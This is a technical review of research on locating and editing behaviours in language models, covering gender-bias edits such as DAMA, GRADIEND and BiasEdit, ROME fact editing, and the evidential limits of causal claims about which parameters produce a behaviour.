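*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies a method from medical statistics to GPT-2. The method separates a treatment's direct effect from its indirect effect. For example, a drug may affect a patient directly, and also indirectly by causing headaches for which the patient takes aspirin, which has its own effect. In a language model, the treatment is a change to the prompt, and an attention head or a neuron corresponds to the aspirin.

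Given the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The *total effect* is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6. To measure the *direct effect*, Vig and colleagues changed "nurse" to "man" but held one component at the value it had for "nurse". To measure the *indirect effect*, they kept "nurse" and gave that component the value it had for "man". A large indirect effect means that the component can pass on much of the change by itself.

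In GPT-2 small, altering the attention of 10 heads had as much effect on WinoBias sentences as altering all 144. The first six of the ten were in layers 4 and 5. Among neurons, the strongest effects came from the word embeddings and the first layer. A GPT-2 with random weights had a total effect of 0.12 on prompts about professions, compared with 112 for the trained model, so the effects result from training.

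The bias may be less concentrated than the figure of 10 heads suggests. Many of the other heads reduced the effect, which lowers the total for all 144, so a few of the strongest heads can match that total even if others also contribute. Because "man" is male by definition, the method finds components that carry gender information of any kind, and these may not be responsible for the stereotype about nurses. Vig and colleagues altered only activations and attention patterns, not weights.

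### DAMA removes a gender signal from the upper layers

Limisiewicz and colleagues tried to separate stereotypes from factual gender before editing the LLaMA models. They gave a model prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and measured y, the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she". They then fitted

y = aₛxₛ + a_f x_f + b

Here xₛ is a human rating of how stereotypically male or female the profession is, from −1 (female) to 1 (male), and x_f is a rating of how male or female the word is by definition. For "lifeguard", xₛ is 0.6 and x_f is 0. With LLaMA 7B's coefficients, aₛ = 0.235 and b = 0.072, the formula predicts that the probability of "he" will exceed that of "she" by 0.6 × 0.235 + 0.072 ≈ 0.21.

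Causal tracing of the MLP outputs pointed to the first few layers at the profession word and to layers 18 to 25 of 32 at the last word of the prompt. The edits targeted the upper layers because these seemed to carry less factual gender information.

Their method, DAMA, edits the second MLP matrix W in layers 21 to 29. For each layer, it first searches for block outputs that would make the model continue with "he", "she" or "they". A regression then finds the 256 directions, out of 4,096, in which the block's ordinary outputs best predict those gendered ones. DAMA removes these directions from everything the block writes:

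W′ = (I − P)W

where I is the identity matrix and P projects a vector onto the 256 directions. Setting a whole row of the matrix to zero, as in the two-neuron example, is the simplest projection of this kind.

| Measure | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype coefficient aₛ | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.249 → 0.185 |
| Factual coefficient a_f | 0.320 → 0.038 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 0.316 → 0.251 |
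| StereoSet stereotype score | 71.9 → 69.3 | 68.4 → 65.7 | 69.5 → 67.1 |
| WinoBias accuracy, stereotypical | 79.3% → 73.1% | 89.0% → 77.1% | 91.2% → 84.7% |
| WinoBias accuracy, anti-stereotypical | 39.0% → 41.6% | 53.0% → 50.4% | 55.5% → 57.5% |
| Perplexity | 26.1 → 28.9 | 20.5 → 19.6 | 19.5 → 20.1 |

The two WinoBias rows are calculated from the overall accuracy and accuracy gap that Limisiewicz and colleagues report, which is possible because the two halves of the test are the same size. The gap narrowed mainly because the models got worse at the stereotypical sentences. LLaMA 30B's gap fell from 36.0 to 26.7 points, but the model got worse at both the stereotypical and the anti-stereotypical sentences.

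In LLaMA 7B, the edit removed almost all of the stereotype effect on professions that Limisiewicz and colleagues hadn't used to compute the edit. But it also removed 88% of the factual effect, which they had hoped to preserve. After "The boy stayed up because", the probability of "he" fell from 54% to 9%, making it less likely than "of" or "the". The stereotype score on StereoSet barely changed, so the result on pronouns after professions did not carry over well even to other sentences about gender.

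Limisiewicz and colleagues varied the number of layers DAMA edited and found that including the last two made both bias and perplexity worse. They didn't apply DAMA to a comparable set of other layers or remove random directions from the same layers. They also tried two other methods on the layers DAMA edited in LLaMA 7B, and the kind of edit made a large difference. MEMIT, a method for changing facts, left the stereotype score at 72.0, while LoRA lowered it to 62.9 but raised perplexity to 51.1.

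### GRADIEND learns a direction from gradients

GRADIEND learns how much to change each of a model's weights, except those in the final prediction layer, without first locating components. For gender, Drechsel and Herbold train it on sentences such as "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could". They compute the gradient of the loss with "she" as the correct word, and again with "he". Both gradients reflect the need for a pronoun in the gap, so subtracting one from the other should leave mainly what distinguishes the two genders.

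A small network then learns to predict this difference d from the first gradient g. It compresses g to a single number h and expands h to a change for every weight:

h = tanh(w · g + c)

d ≈ hu + v

The vectors w, u and v are each as long as the list of the model's editable weights, and c is a number. After training, h is close to 1 for one gender and −1 for the other, and usually near 0 for words unrelated to gender. To edit the model, Drechsel and Herbold choose a value of h and a strength α:

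θ′ = θ₀ + α(hu + v)

If h is 1 for female sentences and −1 for male ones, v is the average of d over both genders. Adding a positive multiple of v makes "she" less likely after Alice and "he" less likely after Bob, which weakens the link between names and pronouns. Adding u instead pushes the model toward one gender in every sentence. This difference would explain why the best setting for the base version of BERT, an older model that fills gaps in text, had h = 0 and a positive α.

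Drechsel and Herbold tried 240 combinations of h and α on each of seven models. They picked the one that best balanced male and female names in 500 sentences such as "My friend, ___, loves taking care of babies" while preserving language ability. The table gives the average probability of each gender's names in these sentences.

| Model | Female, before | Male, before | Female, after | Male, after |
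|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 41.3% | 53.8% | 42.4% | 49.4% |
| RoBERTa | 55.5% | 40.4% | 40.2% | 49.9% |
| GPT-2 | 2.8% | 8.9% | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 11.1% | 16.2% | 10.9% | 17.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 39.7% | 39.9% | 14.7% | 58.7% |

In the last row, editing made a model with balanced averages four times as likely to name a man. The selection score still improved, because it compares the genders within each sentence. The original model must have strongly favoured women in some sentences and men in others. Whether the edited model is less biased depends on whether balance matters within each sentence or on average.

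The independent tests showed modest gains. The StereoSet stereotype score fell from 61.2 to 60.5 in BERT base, from 61.3 to 55.7 in BERT large and from 62.7 to 59.1 in GPT-2. The change in BERT base could be due to chance, since the error margins are about 2 points. SEAT, which measures how close a model's internal representations of gendered names are to those of stereotyped words, improved in BERT base but worsened slightly in BERT large and GPT-2. The language modelling score dropped by an average of only 0.7 points across all seven models.

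Drechsel and Herbold ranked each method on StereoSet and SEAT, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For gender, GRADIEND scored 0.46 and the unedited models scored 0.17. INLP, which removes gender information from activations while the model runs, scored 0.67. GRADIEND combined with INLP had the highest score, 0.88.

The same ranking casts doubt on the benchmarks. Drechsel and Herbold also used GRADIEND to make deliberately biased models, and these ranked above the unedited ones too, at 0.36 for the female-biased versions and 0.32 for the male-biased ones. The female-biased BERT base gave female names a probability of 94.8% and male names 3.4%, yet its stereotype score of 59.0 was closer to the ideal than the debiased model's 60.5. A model that favours women everywhere contradicts many stereotypes about men, which can offset the stereotypes about women that it follows when the score is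 calculated.

Further training on a pronoun task called the Winograd Schema Challenge seemed to reduce bias even more than GRADIEND did. It brought BERT base's stereotype score to 48.6 and RoBERTa's close to 50. But of the 20 task accuracies that Drechsel and Herbold report, 14 are exactly 63.46% and two are 36.54%. These two figures add up to 100%, as they would if each of these models gave the same answer to every yes-or-no question. The training may have damaged the models, and Drechsel and Herbold don't report language modelling scores alongside these results that could rule that out.

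GRADIEND did less well on race and religion. The three race edits had average ranks of 0.36 to 0.58, compared with 0.44 for the unedited models, and the best one lowered the language modelling score by 5.5 points. Drechsel and Herbold attribute the weaker results to noisier training data, in which "Christian" may be a first name and "white" a colour. Each edit also covers only two groups, so one trained on Black and White would not be expected to reduce stereotypes about Asians. For gender, the learned feature worked on names outside the training set. In the BERT models it also extended from "she" and "he" to pairs such as "woman" and "man", but in RoBERTa it seemed specific to the pronouns.

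GRADIEND edits nearly all of a model's weights, so its success isn't evidence that bias resides in a few of them. A later version, described in *The GRADIEND Python Package* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026), can confine the edit to fewer weights. A typical run keeps the 10% of weights with the largest gradients and, after training, 1% of those, or one weight in a thousand. The paper also compares the 1,000 most affected weights for 45 pairs of classes in a multilingual BERT. Related features often shared some of these weights, and race and religion overlapped more than most unrelated pairs. This overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the model links race with religion, since some weights may have large gradients for almost any prediction. The paper includes no controls for this and treats the patterns as hypotheses.

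### BiasEdit trains networks to write the edits

*BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also turns gradients into weight changes, but only in the second MLP matrix of one to three late layers. It trains a small editor network for each matrix. The network takes the gradient of a loss that measures how differently the model treats a stereotypical sentence and its anti-stereotypical counterpart, and outputs a change to the matrix. Training adds a second term, the *retention loss*, which penalises any change in the probabilities for the meaningless sentence.

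Each cell in the table gives the StereoSet stereotype score before and after the edit, with the change in language modelling score in brackets.

| Model | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6 → 49.4 (−8.8) | 61.6 → 56.3 (−5.1) | 62.6 → 53.6 (−1.9) |
| Gemma-2B | 69.3 → 48.6 (−4.8) | 64.2 → 55.9 (−4.4) | 62.4 → 47.4 (−5.4) |
| Mistral-7B | 70.2 → 46.2 (−8.8) | 65.0 → 51.5 (−8.6) | 56.1 → 50.4 (0.0) |
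| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 → 49.2 (−13.4) | 65.0 → 53.5 (−11.8) | 60.9 → 51.1 (−10.0) |

These stereotype scores are far closer to 50 than those of DAMA or GRADIEND. However, the edit lowered Llama 3's language modelling score on the gender sentences from 95.8 to 82.4. A random model scores 50, so Llama 3 lost 29% of its advantage over chance. This doesn't fit Xu and colleagues' statement that the edits have "little to no impact" on language modelling.

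An ablation shows the random-model problem in practice. Without the retention loss, the edited GPT-2 medium had a gender stereotype score of 52.6, close to the ideal of 50. But its language modelling score was 41.0, worse than random, which means that more often than not it gave an unrelated word such as "fish" a higher probability than a word that made sense.

BiasEdit's main results look more general than they are because of how Xu and colleagues evaluated it. The editor networks never saw the test words in training. But at test time, according to the paper, they receive a batch of test sentences with the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions labelled, and compute an edit from that batch. The scores are averages over many such edits, so they show that the networks can equalise pairs they are given, which is easier than producing one edited model that treats unseen pairs equally.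 The same applies to the CrowS-Pairs results, where Llama 3's gender score went from 62.5 to 52.4.

Xu and colleagues tested other wordings by replacing the gap-filling words with synonyms from a dictionary database. After the edit, the stereotype score moved closer to 50 in eight of the 12 combinations of model and bias type, stayed the same in one and moved away in three. Mistral-7B's gender score went from 48.2 to 58.2. But the synonyms alone had brought the unedited models' gender scores to between 45 and 53, so there was little bias left for the edit to remove. Llama 3's three scores after the edit also match its main results to within 0.01 points, which may be a copying error.

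The location results are mixed too. Xu and colleagues used causal tracing on GPT-2 medium and found that the MLPs in the lower layers contributed most to bias. But editing the first three layers damaged language modelling more than editing the last three, especially in Mistral and Llama 3, so they edited late layers. This comparison helps in choosing which layers to edit, but it doesn't test whether particular weights within a layer matter, which would require editing random rows or columns of the same matrices. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fixed sentences, not question answering or free text.

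### Strengthening neurons that oppose bias

Two papers from 2026 look for components that work against bias. In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can often recognise a prejudiced opinion and still produce biased text. Their method, KnowBias, is meant to make more use of that knowledge. They wrote 225 yes-or-no questions about gender, race and religion, such as "Do you think that race influences problem-solving skills?", where the expected answer is "No". They then used integrated gradients to find the MLP neurons that contribute most to the expected answers. KnowBias multiplies these neurons' activations by a constant whenever the model runs.

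KnowBias doesn't change the weights, but scaling the neurons' columns would have the same effect. Pan and colleagues tested it on two Llama 3 models and Qwen3-4B. Its average rank among the methods compared on bias benchmarks was 2.1, where 1 is best. It had the best bias score on BBQ's ambiguous questions for every model and group. It also kept general reasoning closer to the original level than BiasEdit or CRISPR, which eliminates neurons associated with bias.

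The questions used to select the neurons name broad categories such as race, not particular groups, and they look quite different from BBQ's questions. The BBQ results are therefore better evidence of transfer than a test on reworded training sentences would be. Using 45 of the selection questions was enough for strong results. It is less clear that the neurons represent knowledge of bias. Two of the three question types expect "Yes" and the third expects "No", so the selection could include neurons that help the model give a short answer to any question. To test this, researchers could run the same selection on yes-or-no questions about an unrelated subject and then amplify the neurons it finds.

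*I CAN Debias* (2026) looks at attention instead and finds "self-debiasing" neurons mainly in the query and value matrices of deeper layers. Neurons identified with gender examples transferred best to other categories of bias, and in Mistral-7B, deactivating them had the largest effect on every category tested. Neurons identified with examples about nationality or sexuality transferred much less well. An edit derived from one kind of bias may therefore help with others, but a developer can't assume that every such edit will transfer equally well.

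*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses gradients to trace biased outputs to neurons and intervenes on them at a projection layer. It concludes that biased behaviour "can be localized to specific, identifiable subsets of neurons". The other studies disagree about the location. Vig and colleagues found the strongest effects in the embeddings, the first layer and the middle attention heads, Limisiewicz and colleagues in early and mid-upper MLPs, and Xu and colleagues in the lower MLPs. The studies used different models and definitions of bias, and they also searched different components. KnowBias, for example, scored only MLP neurons, so it could not have identified any other component.

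## What does a causal claim about a set of parameters say?

Studies that trace bias to different neurons don't necessarily contradict one another, because they may make different kinds of claim. A claim may be about an edit's effect, the choice of parameters or the location of a behaviour, and each kind needs a precise definition.

### The effect of an edit

Let S be the parameter subset, v its new values, D a set of prompts and m a measure that scores the model's response to a prompt x. The effect of the edit is an average difference:

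effect(S, v, D, m) = average over x in D of [m(edited model, x) − m(original model, x)]

A claim about the effect is incomplete unless it states all four. The same Model Surgery edit to LLaMA2-7B reduced toxicity by 90% on one set of prompts and by 50% on another. The effect also depends on the new values. Doubling a value vector and reversing it change the same weights but push the output in opposite directions.

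Even a small change in the prompts can make a circuit fail. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for 136 pairs of task variants, such as the same task in active and passive sentences. A circuit found on one variant often failed on the other, and in some pairs this happened in both directions.

### Seven claims

| Claim | What it says about the subset S |
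|---|---|
| Sufficient | Some edit confined to S produces the intended change |
| Necessary for the change | No edit that leaves S alone produces the change |
| Necessary for the behaviour | The original behaviour fails without S |
| Specific to the subset | The same kind of edit to a comparable subset has much less effect |
| Specific to the behaviour | The edit leaves other behaviours alone |
| Unique | No other subset of similar size meets the same standard |
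| In use | The unedited model relies on S to produce the behaviour |

One successful edit proves that a set of parameters is sufficient to produce a change in behavior. Proving that the set is necessary is much harder, because no possible edit to the rest of the model can produce the same change. Kasliwal and colleagues nearly found a counterexample in Gemma-3-4B, where editing the lowest-ranked channels gave 92% of the increase in refusals that editing the highest-ranked channels gave.

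A subset can matter more to a task than a random subset does without being specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks in five models. Disabling the components that recurred across a task's examples reduced accuracy more than disabling a random set of the same size. But circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks.

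Uniqueness is a stronger claim than specificity to the subset. An edit can work better on S than on a hundred random subsets even if some untested subset would work equally well.

In research on circuits, "sufficient" has a stricter meaning. Hanna and colleagues require a circuit to perform the task when everything outside it is disrupted. After a parameter edit, the rest of the model still runs and may do most of the computation that produces the behavior.

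### Two small examples

Suppose a model's output is max(a, b), where a and b are the contributions of two components and both equal 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. A researcher who removes one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the model needs at least one of them. Raising a to 2 raises the output to 2, so raising a is sufficient to increase the output even though a isn't necessary for the original output.

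Suppose a model's output is w₁x + w₂x, with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1, and an editor wants to change it from 4x to 6x. Any new weights that add up to 6 work, such as (5, 1), (3, 3) or (4, 2), so there are infinitely many successful edits. The edited models all give the same output for every x, so no behavioural test could show that one edit was in the right place and another wasn't.

The original weights could also have been 4 and 0. Changing the second weight from 0 to 2 would still produce 6x, even though that weight contributed nothing to the original model's output. This edit adds a new mechanism, whereas setting the first weight to zero would remove an existing one.

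If an edit that writes a mechanism succeeds, it shows what the parameters can do with their new values but gives little evidence of what they did before. Removal is more informative about the original model, though it can miss a component, as in the max example. Removal can also create a behaviour. If zeroing some rows makes a model refuse more often, those rows may have suppressed refusal without containing any of the mechanism that produces it. Many practical edits both remove and write. For example, Steer2Edit can turn a neuron that suppresses a behaviour into one that promotes it.

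### When later layers compensate

In the max example, the second component contributes the same amount whether or not the first is present. Language models can also adjust when a component is missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced one layer's attention output with its output on a different prompt and measured the score of the token the model had originally ranked highest.

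They compared the layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the token's score, with its total effect, which includes the later layers' response to the replacement. For most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller, even though the replacement could have made it larger by also disrupting later layers.

In the examples shown, a later attention layer contributed more after the replacement. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. A middle layer that directly added 10 points to the score would therefore appear to add only about 3 in a removal test.

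McGrath and colleagues illustrate complete compensation with a small formula, y = x + f. Normally, x equals the input u. The backup f is 0 when x = u and equals u otherwise. If u = 5, the intact model computes 5 + 0 = 5. With x set to zero, it computes 0 + 5 = 5. Removing x has no total effect, so x is not necessary for the behaviour, even though it supplies the whole output in the intact model.

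Earlier researchers suggested that such backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still has them, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues don't settle whether "responsibility" for the output belongs to the layer that normally has the effect or the one that replaces it. They point out that compensation is usually incomplete, so removal tests still give some information. Their experiments altered activations, but zeroing the weights that write a layer's output would remove the same contribution and should trigger a similar response.

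### When several explanations fit

In statistics, a parameter is *identifiable* if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied this idea to explanations of neural networks. They asked whether the standard tests can single out one explanation, and used networks small enough to check every possible circuit.

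Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in the network that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit on average.

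They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. Changing a correctly matched place should have the same result as changing that step in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so passing this strict causal test didn't establish which algorithm the network used or where the network implemented it.

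The count of 85 probably overstates the number of distinct locations, since adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit can produce another perfect circuit. But choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four gates.

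There is evidence of the same problem in large language models, though they differ greatly from these networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The argument is that a large model has so many possible subsets that some must produce nearly identical outputs, and small differences in output don't change the model's answer if it scores clearly above the alternatives. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

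The problem may be worse in some cases than in others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict or control the model. This is a good defence of an edit meant only to change behaviour. It doesn't support the claim that the behaviour was located in the edited parameters, because that claim rules out alternative explanations.

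### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also succeed by activating a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is

0 · x + 2 · 0 + 1 · x = x

Only the third unit carries the signal to the output. The first unit holds x but is disconnected, because its output weight is 0. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

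Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in the activations from x′ = 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two units. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 5. This is the same output the network gives for x′ = 5, even though the patch leaves the third unit unchanged. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected first unit and uses it to activate the dormant second unit.

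A weight edit can also change the output through a unit that had no effect on it in the original network. Changing the first output weight from 0 to 1, for example, doubles the output.

Real MLP blocks offer many such opportunities. Each block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the neurons' activations have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues tested the model on unfinished sentences. For example, Mary and John go to a store and John then gives some milk to someone, so the right next word is "Mary", the name that hasn't been repeated. The researchers searched for directions that encode the order of the two names, patched along them, and measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. A figure above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

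| What the patch replaced | In the layer-8 MLP | In the residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation along the direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the direction's disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as expected if the model uses that direction. In the MLP, the effect depended mostly on the disconnected part and vanished when the whole activation was replaced. Makelov and colleagues even found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

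They then extended the argument to rank-one weight edits, which the fact-editing method ROME uses. Subtracting a vector's contribution from an MLP's activations is equivalent to a rank-one change to the MLP's second matrix. In GPT-2 XL, they found such activation changes that closely imitated ROME edits in many middle layers. Removing the disconnected part eliminated almost all of the effect on the new fact's probability. This could explain why fact edits can succeed in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Steer2Edit can't work this way, because it only rescales what a component already writes along the steering vector.

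Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the disconnected part is a bad test. In the copying network, they apply it to the third unit, which does carry the signal. The part of that unit's direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so a genuine direction fails the test.

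Their calculation leaves this vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1, and at that length the genuine direction passes, with an output of 5. But the misleading direction passes too, because in a network with a single output, only one direction can affect that output. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network at either length. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the directions' roles. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream.

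Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, so a component is important if patching it removes nearly half the preference, even if that alone seldom changes the answer. Wu and colleagues' criticism of a separate experiment on facts is harder to answer. That experiment fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so the fitting may only have found a way to produce one particular answer.

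The two groups agree about where GPT-2 represents the order of the names. Wu and colleagues also found it in the residual stream after layer 8, where their patches succeeded in about 70% of cases, and found almost none of it in the MLP. They disagree mainly about what to call a patch to the MLP that works anyway. Wu and colleagues regard it as a discovery about the network's latent structure, not an illusion. Still, the result of replacing the whole MLP activation is strong evidence against the claim that GPT-2 uses the MLP to represent this order. The model could still be using the MLP if it contained two signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely.

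### States that training never produced

The result of a removal test also depends on what replaces the removed part. Hanna and colleagues warn that zeroing a component can disrupt a model by putting it into an unfamiliar state, even if the component was unimportant. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zeroing neurons led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with those from other inputs.

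In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) reduce this ambiguity by combining two tests. They varied the number of Bs and Cs in prompts to Pythia-410M, which changed the model's preference between two answer words. The removal test zeroes the outputs of a set of attention heads and measures how much of that change disappears. The recovery test replaces those outputs with the heads' average outputs from prompts with the other letter count, and measures how closely the model's preference shifts to match its preference on those prompts. Disrupting the model could produce a good removal score, but it is unlikely to shift the preference by the right amount in the right direction.

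Removing sets of 1 to 12 heads eliminated 65.5% to 91.6% of the change, depending on the order of the letters. Li and colleagues also zeroed eight heads, which they had selected using only letter prompts, while the model judged which of two statements had more reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points when they zeroed random heads from the same layers. The general disruption from zeroing eight heads therefore can't explain most of the drop.

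They use "necessity" and "sufficiency" only for the results of these two tests. The rest of the model stays active during recovery, so a high score doesn't show that the heads could do the task by themselves.

Patching can replace an activation with another that the model produces, but a trained model has only one value for each weight, so a weight has no such natural replacement.

### From modules to individual weights

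A causal result for a large component doesn't automatically apply to its parts. Das and Roy (2026) give an example in *Where, What, and How to Forget*. Their method, LOCUS, is meant to remove a dangerous capability, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons, while preserving the model's other abilities.

They first test modules, working down from whole layers to attention and MLP blocks and then to individual weight matrices. Each dangerous question has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. To measure necessity, they patch a module's activation from the harmless question into the dangerous one and see how much the model's preference for the correct answer falls. To measure sufficiency, they patch in the opposite direction. They add the two scores and keep the top 20% of modules at each stage. A module that scores 0.8 on necessity and 0 on sufficiency therefore ranks the same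 as one that scores 0.4 on both.

Within the selected matrices, Das and Roy switch to attribution. They score each weight by the size of its value times its gradient and, by default, put the top 1% in the mask. They state that their "causal claim therefore applies to module-level interventions", and their evidence for individual weights is only the attribution estimate.

LOCUS reduced Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on dangerous questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its performance on general benchmarks. As a control, Das and Roy applied the intervention to the same number of randomly chosen modules. The selected modules generally gave a larger reduction, especially when few modules were edited, which supports the choice of modules. Testing the choice of weights would require keeping the modules fixed and editing a random 1% of the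 weights inside them.

The edit also isn't confined to that 1%. Before training the masked weights, LOCUS removes a set of input directions from each selected matrix:

W′ = W(I − λQQᵀ)

Here the columns of Q are the directions associated with the capability, and λ sets the strength of the edit. The formula doesn't include the mask, so the edit generally changes weights throughout the matrix. The success of the whole procedure therefore can't show that the top 1% were sufficient.

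A module's output depends on its input as well as its weights, so patching the output can transfer information that earlier layers had already computed. A matrix that merely passes on a dangerous answer could therefore score highly on both of Das and Roy's tests.

Finer components don't necessarily give better explanations. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits made of individual neurons differed between tasks, unlike circuits made of whole blocks. But the neuron circuits also varied between examples of the same task, so a claim about a few neurons may be true for one prompt and false for another.

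## Does a successful edit show where a behaviour is located?

Researchers often defend a claim about where a behaviour is located by pointing to an edit that worked. They use a selector to choose a place in the model, edit that place, and, if the behaviour changes as expected, conclude that it was located there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) cites more than a dozen studies that check their conclusions this way.

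How much a success proves depends on how often the edit would have succeeded in the wrong place:

odds after the edit = odds before × P(success if the behaviour is there) / P(success if it isn't)

If an edit succeeds 90% of the time where the behaviour is located and 10% of the time elsewhere, a success multiplies the odds that the edited place is the right one by 9. Those odds don't change if the edit succeeds 90% of the time everywhere. One study of facts and one of truthfulness have tested how well edits work in places that the selection method didn't favour.

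### The ROME fact edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the best-known version of the argument in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They applied causal tracing to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the state at layer 15 for the last token of the name brought back 8.7 points. MLP blocks contributed much more to this recovery than attention did, so Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about the subject.

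They tested the idea by rewriting facts with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats the second MLP matrix W in one layer as a memory that returns the value Wk for the key k. To make the model describe the physicist Pierre Curie as working in medicine, ROME takes three steps:

1. It averages the neurons' activations at the last token of "Pierre Curie" over texts with different openings. This gives the key k₀.
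2. It uses gradient descent to find a block output v₀ that makes the model answer "medicine". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Pierre Curie is a".
3. It changes W so that k₀ returns v₀, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact formula:

W′ = W + (v₀ − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k₀)ᵀ / (k₀ · C⁻¹k₀)

The matrix C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text, and its inverse reduces the edit's effect along directions that ordinary keys use heavily. Suppose C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and k₀ = (1, 1). The edit then changes the output for k₀ by the full v₀ − Wk₀, for (0, 1) by four fifths of that, and for (1, 0), the heavily used direction, by only one fifth.

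Meng and colleagues tested ROME by using it to insert false statements into GPT-2 XL. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the correct one, and the percentage in which it still assigned a higher probability to the correct answer for similar subjects.

| GPT-2 XL | New answer, same prompt | New answer, reworded prompts | Correct answer, similar subjects |
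|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |

Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject, and its edits carried over to reworded prompts best around layer 18, close to the peak in the tracing results. They took this agreement as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts. Their argument was better than the usual one because they had also tested edits at other locations.

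### Tracing and editing the same fact

The comparison used averages over many facts, and tracing effects and editing success can peak at the same layers on average without doing so for individual facts. Suppose every fact is easiest to edit in early layers, and tracing effects are also strongest there on average. The averages would match even if the facts with their strongest tracing effects at layer 20 were no easier to edit there.

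Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing for each fact separately. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, they restored MLP outputs in windows of five adjacent layers and recorded what fraction of the lost probability came back. They then used ROME to edit the fact at each of nine layers in turn, and measured

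rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised p as far as it could go.

Hase and colleagues found that facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to rewrite there, although they should be if tracing finds the right place to edit. In GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME usually edits, and close to zero at most other layers. In regressions predicting the rewrite score, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

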